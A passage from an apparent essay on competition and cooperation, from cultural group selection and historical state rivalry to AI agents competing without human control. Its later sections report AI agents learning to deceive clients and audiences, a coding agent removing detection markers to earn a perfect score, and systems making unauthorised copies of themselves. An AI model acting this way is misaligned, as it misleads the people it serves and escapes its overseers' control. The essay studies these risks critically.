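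Genes seldom meet this condition, because migration keeps mixing the groups. Learned norms can survive migration if newcomers copy the locals, or if the locals punish those who do not. This is the main argument for cultural group selection, but Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, doubts that people adopt their group's norms so readily. People often reshape norms to suit themselves. They may also defend their group partly out of self-interest, because they would suffer if it lost.

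Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested one prediction of the theory with 759 herders from nine clans in Kenya. The herders were more willing to cooperate with members of other groups if those groups had similar norms. Handley and Mathew see this as a sign that competition between cultural groups shaped the norms, but people may instead find it easier to trust those whose customs they understand.

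### Altruism and hostility together

Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated twenty groups of 26 adults over thousands of generations. Each person was either altruistic or selfish towards the group, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial"). Altruists helped their group at a loss to themselves. Tolerant people gained from peaceful contact with tolerant people in other groups. When two groups became hostile, only the parochial altruists fought, and the side with more of them was more likely to win. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides died. The losing side also lost civilians, and the winners' children took the places of the dead.

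The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most people were tolerant and selfish, and 4 per cent were parochial altruists. In the warlike state, two-thirds were parochial altruists and three-quarters of the meetings between groups were hostile. The population could move from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Altruism and hostility could spread only together, because hostility caused the wars that altruists helped their groups to win.

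In Choi and Bowles's simulations, people who were kind to their own group and tolerant of others, the combination closest to moral universalism, never stayed common for long. This result depends partly on the assumption that a group's size was fixed unless it conquered another, which meant a generous and peaceful group could not outgrow its neighbours by being healthier or better fed. The simulations therefore show that war could have favoured altruism, without showing that war was necessary for it.

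Choi and Bowles modelled the traits as genetic, but they acknowledged that nobody had found such genes. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic interpretation implausible. It is still unclear whether people learn these attitudes during a conflict and lose them in peacetime.

### How deadly ancestral war was

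Samuel Bowles then asked whether ancestral wars had killed enough people for this process to matter. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?* (2009), he collected 15 estimates from archaeological sites and eight from studies of more recent foragers. On average, conflict between groups accounted for 14 per cent of deaths, with estimates ranging from zero at a site in Niger to 46 per cent at one in Nubia.

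He then calculated how much an altruistic behaviour could reduce a person's expected number of children and still spread. With war deaths as common as among the Murngin of northern Australia (21 per cent), the limit was 13 per cent. With the 4.5 per cent found among the nearby Anbara, it was about 3 per cent. Without competition between groups, even a 3 per cent reduction would shrink altruists from 90 to 10 per cent of a group in 150 generations.

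These limits depend on how much altruists help a group win, which Bowles could not measure. He assumed that a group with ten percentage points more altruists than its enemy would win about 60 per cent of the time. If it won only 55 per cent of the time, the limits would be half as high.

The data on deaths are also uncertain. Archaeologists may be more likely to publish a skeleton with an arrowhead in it than one without, which would make war look more common than it was. But most arrows never struck bone, so many victims of war leave no sign of how they died. In *Pinker's List* (2013), the anthropologist Brian Ferguson disputes the claim that prehistoric war killed enough people to shape human psychology.

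Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg raised a different objection in 2013. They studied 148 killings in 21 mobile forager societies and classed most as homicides, not acts of war. In *Comment on Fry and Soderberg* (2013), Bowles replied that his model depends on the share of all deaths caused by attacks between groups, even when the motive was personal. He added that their sample left out settled foragers, some of whom fought a great deal, and that the societies in it lived under states that tried to suppress fighting. His reply answers the objection to his model but does not make the prehistoric evidence more representative.

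Glowacki (2024) concludes in *The controversial origins of war and peace* that cooperation between groups and small-scale war are both older than farming. If so, our ancestors may have had reasons to develop tolerance as well as hostility.

### War and the growth of states

Larger societies need people to cooperate with strangers, or at least to obey the same officials. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013), Turchin, Currie and colleagues tested whether war could explain where such societies arose. They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres across and simulated the farming communities in them from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Communities could acquire demanding norms and institutions, such as trust between ethnic groups or a professional bureaucracy, but lost them more easily than they gained them. Communities with more of these norms and institutions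 usually won wars, and the losers might then adopt the winners' culture. Chariots, cavalry and other military technology spread from the Eurasian steppe and made conquest more decisive.

Turchin and colleagues compared their model's results with historical maps of states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres. The model explained 65 per cent of the variation in where and when such states existed. When they removed the spread of military technology from the model, it explained only 16 per cent.

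The fit is impressive, but the maps record only the size of states. Turchin and colleagues had no data on the norms that were supposed to hold these states together, so an empire that ruled by terror, as Assyria partly did, counts the same as one whose subjects trusted one another. The model explained 65 per cent of the variation only with the best settings, although it still explained about half with a broad range of settings. The 7,941 data points are also far from independent, since one empire could cover hundreds of neighbouring squares. Finally, goods and ideas travelled across the steppe too, but they did not test a rival model in which trade, rather than weapons, spread from there.

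In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity in human history*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) used Seshat, a databank of past societies, to test 17 possible causes of social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. *Rise of the war machines*, another Seshat study, found that a state's size and form of government had no major effect on its military technology. This is evidence against the reverse explanation, that large states had better weapons because they could afford them.

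The agreement between these studies is weaker support than it seems, because they share a databank. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of this kind of research, found that six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity used Seshat. Historians know little about many early societies, so researchers must decide how to treat the gaps. An earlier Seshat study, on whether moralising gods appeared before or after large societies, was retracted in 2021 after critics showed that it treated missing records as evidence that a society had no such beliefs. That mistake shows how much a result can depend on such decisions, though it doesn't refute the work on warfare.

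### People who have lived through war

Researchers can measure cooperation more directly by studying recent wars. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, John Bellows and Edward Miguel found that people whose households had suffered more violence were more likely to vote and attend community meetings. Michal Bauer and colleagues had people in Sierra Leone and Georgia play sharing games. Those who had experienced war between the ages of about seven and twenty shared more equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders.

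Böhm and colleagues found part of this pattern among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who often fight their neighbours. They compared 61 people in a border area near hostile groups with 50 in the interior, several days' walk away. In the border area, 54 per cent had recently taken part in violent conflict, compared with 16 per cent in the interior. People in the border area were moderately more generous to a Nyangatom they didn't know. When dividing money between a Nyangatom and a member of a hostile group, people from both areas favoured their own group to about the same degree.

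A survey of Americans in the same paper found the opposite combination. People favoured their own side more when they saw the conflict as more intense, but they were no more willing to give up their own money for that side. Altruism and hostility did not increase together in either study, although Choi and Bowles's model predicts that they would. The Nyangatom also chose where to live and whether to fight, so their results cannot show that fighting made anyone generous.

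Conflict does not always make people on the same side cooperate more. In Belfast, Antonio Silva and Ruth Mace measured donations and whether passers-by posted letters they found in the street. Their study *Cooperation and conflict* found that people in areas with more sectarian conflict helped the other side less but did not help their own side more. In *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, they report that donations fell during riots, whether to a neutral charity, a school on the donor's own side or one on the other side. Most studies find more cooperation after war, but many are based on interviews with survivors years later, when rebuilding may have given people other reasons to work together.

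This evidence does not show that moral progress requires killing. Bowles thinks conflict will remain important for progress but need not be violent. In a passage quoted in Collins's *Conflict and social evolution*, he mentions the victories of abolitionists, workers and women who demanded the vote. Rivalry between states sometimes helped such people, because a government trying to defeat or outshine another needed their skills, service or good opinion.

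### Rulers who competed for refugees

In October 1685 Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes, which had protected France's Protestants, the Huguenots. Within weeks Frederick William, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia, invited them to settle in his lands. The Thirty Years' War had emptied many of his towns, and he needed taxpayers and craftsmen. In the Edict of Potsdam he offered them houses, building materials, years without taxes, entry to the guilds and worship in French. Some 20,000 came, and by 1700 about a fifth of Berlin's people were French. The economist Erik Hornung found that towns where more Huguenots had settled had more productive textile workshops a century later. The result held when he used towns' population losses in the Thirty Years' War as an instrument for where Huguenots settled.

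Rivalry mattered here because the refugees could also settle in the Dutch Republic or England, so a ruler who wanted weavers had to offer good terms. No campaign within Prussia had demanded their admission, and many local craftsmen resented the competition. But Frederick William was a Calvinist like the Huguenots, so he may have welcomed them partly as fellow believers.

His treatment of Jews helps to separate his economic motives from his religious ones. In 1671 he admitted fifty Jewish families whom the emperor had expelled from Vienna. They did not share his faith, but he wanted their money and trade. He chose wealthy families, limited their protection to twenty years and did not allow them a synagogue. Economic need could therefore produce some toleration without shared belief, but this toleration was conditional, and poor Jews had little to offer him.

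France's treatment of the Huguenots shows that rivalry between states could be a weak incentive to grant rights. In 1689 the military engineer Vauban urged the government to let the Huguenots return, because France had lost money, craftsmen and thousands of sailors and soldiers, some of whom now served its enemies. Louis XIV refused, although he was at war with much of Europe. French Protestants did not regain legal recognition until 1787.

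### Soldiers and the vote

Max Weber believed that democracy had military origins, because rulers who needed disciplined infantry had to give ordinary men a share of power. Britain in 1918 fits this idea well. Before the First World War, about two men in five could not vote, and during the war many soldiers who could were about to lose that right because they no longer met the residence rules. Few politicians wanted to tell men in the trenches that they could not vote in the next election. The Representation of the People Act gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men of 19 who had served in the war. It also barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years, which suggests that Parliament saw the vote partly as a reward for service.

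The same act gave the vote to women over 30 who met a property qualification. Women's war work had made it harder to argue against giving them the vote, but many of those who had worked in munitions factories were too young to benefit and had to wait until 1928. The war gave British campaigners leverage and perhaps determined the date, but it did not create the demand for women's suffrage. The campaign was half a century old by 1918, and New Zealand had given women the vote in 1893 without any such war.

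Mass armies did not always bring equal votes. A government that can force men to fight has less need to bargain with them. Prussia made military service compulsory in 1814, yet from 1849 to 1918 it elected its own parliament under a system that gave the rich far more voting power than the poor. The German parliament, however, had equal male suffrage from 1871.

In 1916 Blaise Diagne, the first black African elected to the French parliament, secured full citizenship for people from four colonial towns in Senegal. In return, they became liable for the same military service as other citizens. These townspeople could already elect a deputy to bargain for them. France also conscripted men from the rest of its West African territory, but most of them remained colonial subjects.

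### Segregation and the Cold War

After 1945 the United States competed with the Soviet Union for influence in Asia and Africa, where newspapers reported lynchings and segregated schools in detail. The legal historian Mary Dudziak argues in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) that embarrassment over this coverage gave American governments a reason to support reform. In 1952 the Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to rule against school segregation, partly because discrimination provided material for communist propaganda. The court did so in *Brown v. Board of Education* in May 1954, and the government's radio station, Voice of America, quickly broadcast the news abroad.

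Dudziak describes how this pressure affected one man's case. In 1958 Jimmy Wilson, a black man in Alabama, faced execution for stealing less than two dollars. People around the world wrote to the governor in protest. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the governor about the reaction abroad, and the governor commuted the sentence to life imprisonment.

Foreign opinion probably did more to strengthen the civil rights movement than to start it. Black lawyers had been winning cases against segregated universities since the 1930s, and black voters in northern cities gave politicians another reason to act. The opinion in *Brown* does not mention the Cold War, so nobody can tell how much the Cold War influenced the judges. The ruling also changed little by itself. Ten years later, only about one black child in a hundred in the former Confederate states attended school with white children.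 Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 after protesters in Birmingham, Alabama, faced police dogs and fire hoses in front of cameras and so created the pictures that embarrassed the government abroad.

The Cold War also hurt campaigners. The State Department took away the singer Paul Robeson's passport in 1950, partly because he criticised American racism while abroad, and accusations of communism weakened left-wing civil rights groups. Dudziak thinks foreign pressure eased in the mid-1960s, once Congress had passed laws that diplomats could point to. Poverty and segregated housing in northern cities were harder to fix and did less damage to the country's reputation.

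Cold War rivalry helped people whose treatment could affect its outcome, much as Prussia had welcomed wealthy Jews because it wanted their money, but it did not protect people who seemed to stand in the way of winning. Six weeks after the *Brown* decision, a CIA-organised invasion forced Guatemala's elected president to resign, because Washington feared communist influence in his government.

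## How competition among AI agents differs from competition among people

Rivalry between states helped people whose work, money or good opinion governments wanted. AI agents may give the powerful less reason to want any of these. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, taking actions such as buying, selling or negotiating. If such agents compete and nobody controls the competition, their values might improve, degrade or turn into something people would not recognise as values. History has no record of such competition, so arguments about the outcome rest on comparisons with human and biological evolution and on a few mathematical models.

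### The case for hope

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the essayist Scott Alexander feared that competition would strip away everything people care about. AIs can copy themselves very quickly, so they might multiply until resources became scarce, and any AI that then spent resources on something other than growth would lose to one that did not. The AI researcher Beren Millidge answered him in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. Humans also evolved under harsh competition, he argued, and they developed kindness, friendship and love because groups could beat people who fought alone. Even anger helps, because it moves people to punish cheats. Societies then turned what they had learned about cooperation into rules such as "thou shalt not steal".

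Millidge named six conditions for this to happen. Agents need roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. Their dealings must be positive-sum, and they must be able to punish cheating. They also need memory and reputation, and enough communication to make agreements. Finally, their computing power must be limited. People follow a general rule against stealing partly because they cannot work out every case in which theft would benefit them, and an agent that could might not need the rule.

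He does not assume that AIs will meet these conditions. One agent may become far stronger than the rest, and agents with a single fixed aim would have less to trade than people, who want many things. But he thinks AIs might cooperate better than people, because they could communicate faster and remember more.

A commenter on the talk's transcript objected that Millidge had not clearly distinguished valuing a friend from finding one useful. People drop useful habits as soon as the habits stop working, as a child who used to ask for lifts stops asking after growing up. An AI that cooperated only because doing so was useful would betray its partners just as readily. Someone who appears to be Millidge replied, agreeing that competition does not always produce goodness and that cooperation among AIs need not include humans. The human precedent is also less encouraging than the talk implies, since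 in Choi and Bowles's simulations war spread altruism only together with hostility to outsiders.

### Selfish agents and futures nobody chose

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is an early argument for worrying about competition among AI agents. Natural selection requires only that things vary, pass on their traits and differ in success. AI development already meets these conditions, since companies build different systems, base new ones on old ones and keep those that do best. Hendrycks expects the winners to be selfish, meaning they pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. For example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", so a firm that uses the first will sometimes do better. Firms that check every decision their agents make will also fall behind those that do not.

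Hendrycks doubts that the usual sources of cooperation would protect people. AIs would have reason to return favours only while humans had favours to offer. Kinship would offer little protection, since humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. A group of AIs might also do better without slower human members. Hendrycks also considers the hope, drawn from Singer, that more intelligent AIs would reason their way to better morals. Such reasoning would protect people only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, they are good for humans, and AIs that know them act on them. A powerful AI that accepted utilitarianism, for instance, might decide to replace humans with AIs that could enjoy more pleasure.

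Competition can also change the world without making anyone selfish. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

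Assadi thinks a world government, strong agreements among many states, or a large advantage for defenders over attackers could each prevent an evolutionary future. If nothing else could, and humanity doesn't die out first, the chance of such a future is at least the chance that all three fail. Someone who gives each safeguard an even chance of existing if the others are absent must then put the risk at one in eight or more. These odds are only illustrative, but they show how confident a person must be in at least one safeguard to dismiss the danger.

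In a July 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that writers on competition often treat as one. In some contests everyone ends up worse off, as when two states build arsenals that neither wanted. Both would gain from a treaty, so better ways to make and enforce promises could solve the problem. In other contests, agents with good values lose because of those values, and the winners have no reason to agree to a treaty.

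A good agent cannot always copy a successful strategy without giving up what it values. Optimists assume it can, because an agent that wants to help people could gather resources as ruthlessly as one that wants to make paperclips, and put them to better use at the end. Carlsmith's counterexample is an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible, which he compares to a locust. Suppose this agent reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another spends a little on leisure and care for the weak and grows by 9 per cent. The second can match the first only by giving up the leisure and care it values. If it keeps them and the two start equal, the first will be about 2.5 times as large after a century and 96 times as large after five centuries.

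Good agents may also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie, stop to consider whether they are making a mistake, or have fragile humans to protect. But growing more slowly destroys an agent only if a larger one can take what it has. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and so estimated that unrestrained locusts would reduce the future's value by about a fifth. Carlsmith is wary of being so confident about space warfare.

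### Domesticated or feral

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but deny that this must make AI selfish. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they have, yet most breeds are friendly because people stopped aggressive dogs from breeding. By the usual definition, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, applies this to AI, noting that GPT-4 did not produce its own successor after beating rivals in the wild. Developers decide which systems to build and release, and they try to remove dangerous behaviour, while even hostile governments want weapons that obey them.

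Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could become very dangerous if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision, so the two sides disagree mostly about how far away this is. *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists and AI researchers Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, makes much the same distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment determines which AIs reproduce.

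But people who breed AIs can also fail. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) points out that people will have to judge increasingly complex AIs by their outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic fault. It also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, and exploited weaknesses in other computers to make unauthorised copies. Such copying removes one of the obstacles to evolution in the wild, though it does not amount to evolution in the wild by itself.

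Another problem with Boudry's argument is that domestication protects the owner more than anyone else. The dogs that the French army shipped from Cuba in 1803 to hunt rebels in Saint-Domingue were thoroughly domesticated. Obedient AI agents could likewise serve companies or armies that mean to harm others. The argument is a good reason to doubt that AIs will soon turn on their makers, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will harm other people.

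### Copied skills and unneeded workers

In the Indian ports Jha studied, peace lasted partly because Hindus could not copy or seize what Muslim traders supplied. Software is much easier to copy than a network of overseas contacts. When one AI agent learns a skill, its owner can give it to thousands of others. Two agents that can both do everything have little reason to trade, though they would still have some reason if they controlled different land, power plants or private data. Millidge also expects agents to specialise, because energy used for one ability is not available for another.

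Boudry and Friederich argue that when developers borrow improvements from one another, lines of descent mix and natural selection weakens somewhat. This may help, because a careful company can adopt a reckless rival's best idea without becoming reckless itself. But a profitable form of deception could spread in the same way.

People are in a weaker position than AIs because AIs can learn human skills but people cannot match an AI's speed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions could gradually stop responding to human needs, even if no AI rebels. The history of voting rights makes this plausible. In 1918, the British Parliament found it hard to refuse the vote to men in the trenches, but citizens could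 not claim the vote in return for military service if machines did the fighting.

Carlsmith agrees that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a guard for a child still decides, out of love, whom the guard protects. Similarly, each person might own an AI agent that earned money and defended their interests. People would then live off what they owned and depend on laws or force to keep it. The Bandanese had nutmeg and willing buyers, but they lost their islands because they could not defend them.

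### Copies, reputation and size

Reputation could keep medieval merchants honest only if others knew who had cheated. An AI agent that cheats could return under a new name, or its owner could delete it and start a fresh copy. The trader in the earlier example earns 1 from each honest deal or 3 by cheating, and gives each deal 0.9 times the weight of the one before. If traders who cheat can sometimes escape their records and carry on as before, honesty pays only if they fail to escape at least 22 per cent of the time.

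Greater patience, by contrast, should make AI agents more honest. They need not age or retire, and Millidge expects them to plan further ahead than people do. If the trader gives each deal 0.99 times the weight of the one before, a 2 per cent chance of losing the business for good is enough to keep it honest. So a long-lived agent that others can identify should be more reliable than a human merchant, though a disposable one should be less reliable.

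Identical copies might also share a reputation. If one copy cheats, partners have reason to distrust the rest. That gives the developer a reason to prevent cheating, much as Greif thought medieval towns had reason to make their merchants pay their debts. Identical copies would probably behave alike in the same situation, unlike the townspeople, so judging them together would be less unfair.

Copying could also undermine the equal power that Millidge's argument requires. He argues that ancient Egypt never conquered the world, even though each conquest could pay for the next, because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might rebel and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. This would remove one of the main limits on the size of empires, unless the copies drifted apart and began to serve themselves. Millidge compares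 such copies to cancer cells, which multiply at the body's expense.

### Agents that can read or join each other

People judge a stranger's honesty from their face, words and record. AI agents might be able to inspect one another's code or internal states, which Millidge thinks could make deception nearly impossible. They would then gain from cooperation that people miss out on because they can't trust each other. Some virtues might also disappear, because agents that can't deceive one another would not need a norm of honesty.

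Assadi doubts that inspection will work so well. If future AIs resemble today's neural networks, their workings may be almost as obscure to other AIs as our brains are to us. Even ordinary code can mislead experts. A 2015 programming contest invited entrants to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest but would let a country pass off other objects as warheads. A country could make the winning program accept an object with only a tiny amount of fissile material.

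AI agents might also merge. One commenter on Millidge's talk imagined a mind that wants paperclips meeting a much weaker one that wants staples. If the weaker mind has 1 per cent of the bargaining power, the two could become a single agent that cares 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples, and both would avoid the losses of a fight. People without bargaining power would get no share, and at present they could not join such a mind anyway. Millidge hopes that brain-computer interfaces will let them take part. Merging could make conflict between AIs rarer, but it could also make them harder for outsiders to restrain.

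### Fast and partly directed change

Human generations last decades, while Hendrycks thinks AI generations could last minutes. AI development also does not depend on random mutation, because engineers, and increasingly AI systems themselves, choose what to change. Lo and Zhao (2026) simulated the difference this makes in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. After the environment changed, only one individual in 10,000 had the best behaviour. Selection alone took about 145 generations to recover 99 per cent of the lost growth. Recovery took 22 generations when individuals could also learn and pass on what they had learned, and about six when, in addition, they could try out a modified version of themselves in each generation.

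The exact numbers depend on the settings, but the safety implication does not. When Lo and Zhao gave the self-modifying agents a slightly wrong target, the agents reached the wrong behaviour just as efficiently, and more searching only got them there sooner. Lo and Zhao cite a real case in which a self-improving coding agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers researchers used to detect made-up tool use.

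Rapid change in AI agents helps if people can recognise good behaviour and select for it, because they can then correct a fault in days. Otherwise, a fault may spread before anyone understands it. Trading communities in Indian ports had centuries to develop institutions that kept the peace. People may have far less time to do the same for AI agents. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) assumes that humans will "at least initially" control which AIs receive computing power, but does not assume that this control will last.

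### Values learned from human writing

Evolution had to produce human kindness from nothing, whereas today's AI agents start with much of human morality. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models absorb human values along with knowledge because they learn from human writing. He adds that they lack the drives for survival and dominance that evolution gave animals, and that they take their goals from users. If he is right, AIs would enter competition with much better values and motives than early humans did.

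This advantage may not last. Human writing also records fraud, conquest and excuses for both. An agent could resist being switched off without an evolved fear of death, because it cannot finish most tasks once it is off. Heylighen thinks this argument assumes that agents can work out their goals more completely than is possible, but the self-copying that Müller and colleagues cite suggests that agents can act in such ways without evolved drives. Good starting values will also fade if agents that drop them do better. They matter most if people use the time before then to decide what competition will reward.

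### What buyers reward

For now, customers make much of that decision. Boudry points to aviation, a competitive industry that became much safer because passengers avoid airlines they think are unsafe. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. Buyers who want safe and truthful AI agents should similarly reward the companies that make them.

But airline passengers are choosing their own safety, whereas British shoppers who bought slave-grown Cuban sugar after 1846 did not suffer from the way planters produced it, and many were content to pay less. A buyer may likewise prefer an AI agent that bargains harder, misleads a rival or passes a cost to someone else. Carlsmith notes that markets also give more weight to people with more money. If AI agents come to own most of the wealth, other agents will compete to satisfy them.

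Even buyers who want helpful agents can fail to encourage them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI and human populations that affect each other's growth, and finds that it matters whom the humans reward. Suppose ten families of AI compete, and one uses 2 units of computing power to help people, who gratefully provide 10 more units in return. If all ten families share these equally, the helpful family has a net loss of 1, while each rival gains 1 without helping. If the helpful family receives all 10, it has a net gain of 8. In this invented example, selection favours kindness only when people can tell which family was kind and reward only that family. An agent that merely seems helpful would collect the same reward, so buyers need the kind of testing that Müller and colleagues consider unreliable.

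### What it would take to curb competition

States and companies could end some harmful contests by agreement, because everyone involved would gain. Agreement would not be enough for contests that agents with good values lose. For these, Carlsmith suggests that someone might have to forbid the creation of agents that want only to grow, or limit how fast anyone may reproduce, arm or expand into space. An authority enforcing these limits everywhere would have to stop dangerous newcomers while they were still weak. Carlsmith compares such an authority to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

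Müller and colleagues call for immediate regulation because they think a risk that might include the collapse of society warrants a response before it is certain. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose first measuring how far a particular system can copy itself, vary and pass on its traits, so that regulators know when to control its reproduction. Their proposal could avoid restricting systems that cannot evolve, but it depends on measurements that nobody has yet agreed on.

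Whoever controlled the competition could also make their own values permanent, a danger called value lock-in. Past dictators died, and their successors often disagreed with them. Assadi observes that AI systems could preserve a ruler's instructions exactly, enforce them indefinitely, and return to an earlier version of themselves if their goals began to drift. A world government would also have no rivals to show its subjects a better way of life or to punish it for stagnating. The competition between states that brought the Huguenots to Prussia would end, and refugees would have nowhere to go. Assadi therefore thinks agreements among several powers may be more promising than a single world government.

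Carlsmith still concludes that the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, at least against locust-like values. He is not certain that a world of locusts would be worthless, since its inhabitants would have to be intelligent and might be conscious, but he thinks it could be bad enough that nobody should just let it happen. An audience member suggested banning locusts and letting all other values compete. Carlsmith replied that this would help if few other values had a similar advantage, but that people would also need to check other possibilities, including agents that win because they are less careful.

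## Experiments with AI agents under competition

Researchers have begun to test some of these arguments in simulations where language models, mostly small or older ones, compete as agents. The clearest example of selection among these agents comes from an experiment on arithmetic.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of 20 agents. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received a problem such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936) and earned 100 units for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new agent that had an altered copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no memory or feedback and did not know they could go bankrupt,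 so they could not plan to win.

In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. Agents started with 1,000 units and at first got 37 per cent of answers right. At that rate, an agent would lose an average of 215 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. It needed 80 per cent accuracy to break even. Over ten runs, average accuracy rose to 94 per cent. In the other market, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Prompts from the last rounds included lines such as "Silence is mandatory". The average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent.

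Accuracy fell in the second market even though nobody gained from wrong answers. This happened because accuracy and answer length are correlated traits, meaning they change together because they share a cause. A model that writes out its working uses more tokens and makes fewer mistakes, and the correlation across all 1,751 agents was 0.82. A market that rewarded short answers therefore spread wrong ones too, much as demand for cheap eggs spread factory farming.

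Rewriting the prompts could have changed the agents even without selection. To check this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition with no payments, removing two agents at random each round and copying others at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. Chance could explain this rise (p = 0.12), but the rewriting may also have favoured prompts that encouraged fuller working. If so, selection caused only part of the improvement in the first market, and in the second it outweighed the opposing effect of the rewriting.

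The experiment shows that selection can worsen conduct that nobody set out to change, even if no agent seeks its own advantage. It cannot show whether honesty or kindness would decline, because that depends on whether those traits are correlated with something profitable. The agents never dealt with one another, and getting a sum wrong is not deception. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew that writing out more of the working improves accuracy. The result also required a market that kept paying for wrong answers, and customers who checked the sums would probably have left.

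### Winning over audiences and clients

Deception can help agents more directly when they have to persuade someone. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another model played an audience of 20 people who chose between pairs of messages, and the training reinforced the messages that won. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The table shows the percentage of messages in which a separate model found a problem before and after that version of the training.

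| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten figures rose, although the models had been instructed to stay truthful. One pitch, for example, described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. The paper's 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. Its headline figures for sales and elections are harder to interpret because they pair the gain from one model or training method with the harm from another.

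Competition may also not have caused all of this. Llama's posts became more popular but contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading, yet they won only about 50.5 per cent of contests against the untrained model's. El and Zou had no equivalent of the neutral condition, such as a model trained on random messages, so the training itself may have caused some of the change. When they repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harm fell slightly.

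The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. This test did not measure whether they preferred the misleading ones.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of AI agents bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. The client, also a language model, heard their claims but could not see their real abilities. An auditor could see those abilities but only recorded lies afterwards. In their first sessions, before any adaptation and without permission to deceive, the six models lied at least once in 84 to 94 per cent of cases. After each agent reviewed a session and rewrote its own instructions once, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64 to 78 per cent.

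Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. A single revision by individual agents cannot show that deception meets this definition. Agents guided towards honesty could also win, and Gemini won every contract after such guidance. But guidance towards honesty worked less well than guidance towards deception in new situations. When Qwen used its revised strategy in nine unfamiliar scenarios, it won all of them after guidance towards deception and 67 per cent after guidance towards honesty.

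Even the bidders guided towards honesty may not have been honest. With that guidance, Gemini and Kimi deceived in fewer turns but made more separate deceptive claims per session, 5.3 to 5.4 compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance. The study therefore cannot show how well truthful bidders would have done. Like Adam Smith's ambassador, all the bidders also had little to lose by deceiving, because the client never found out whether the winner could do the work.

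### Copying successful users

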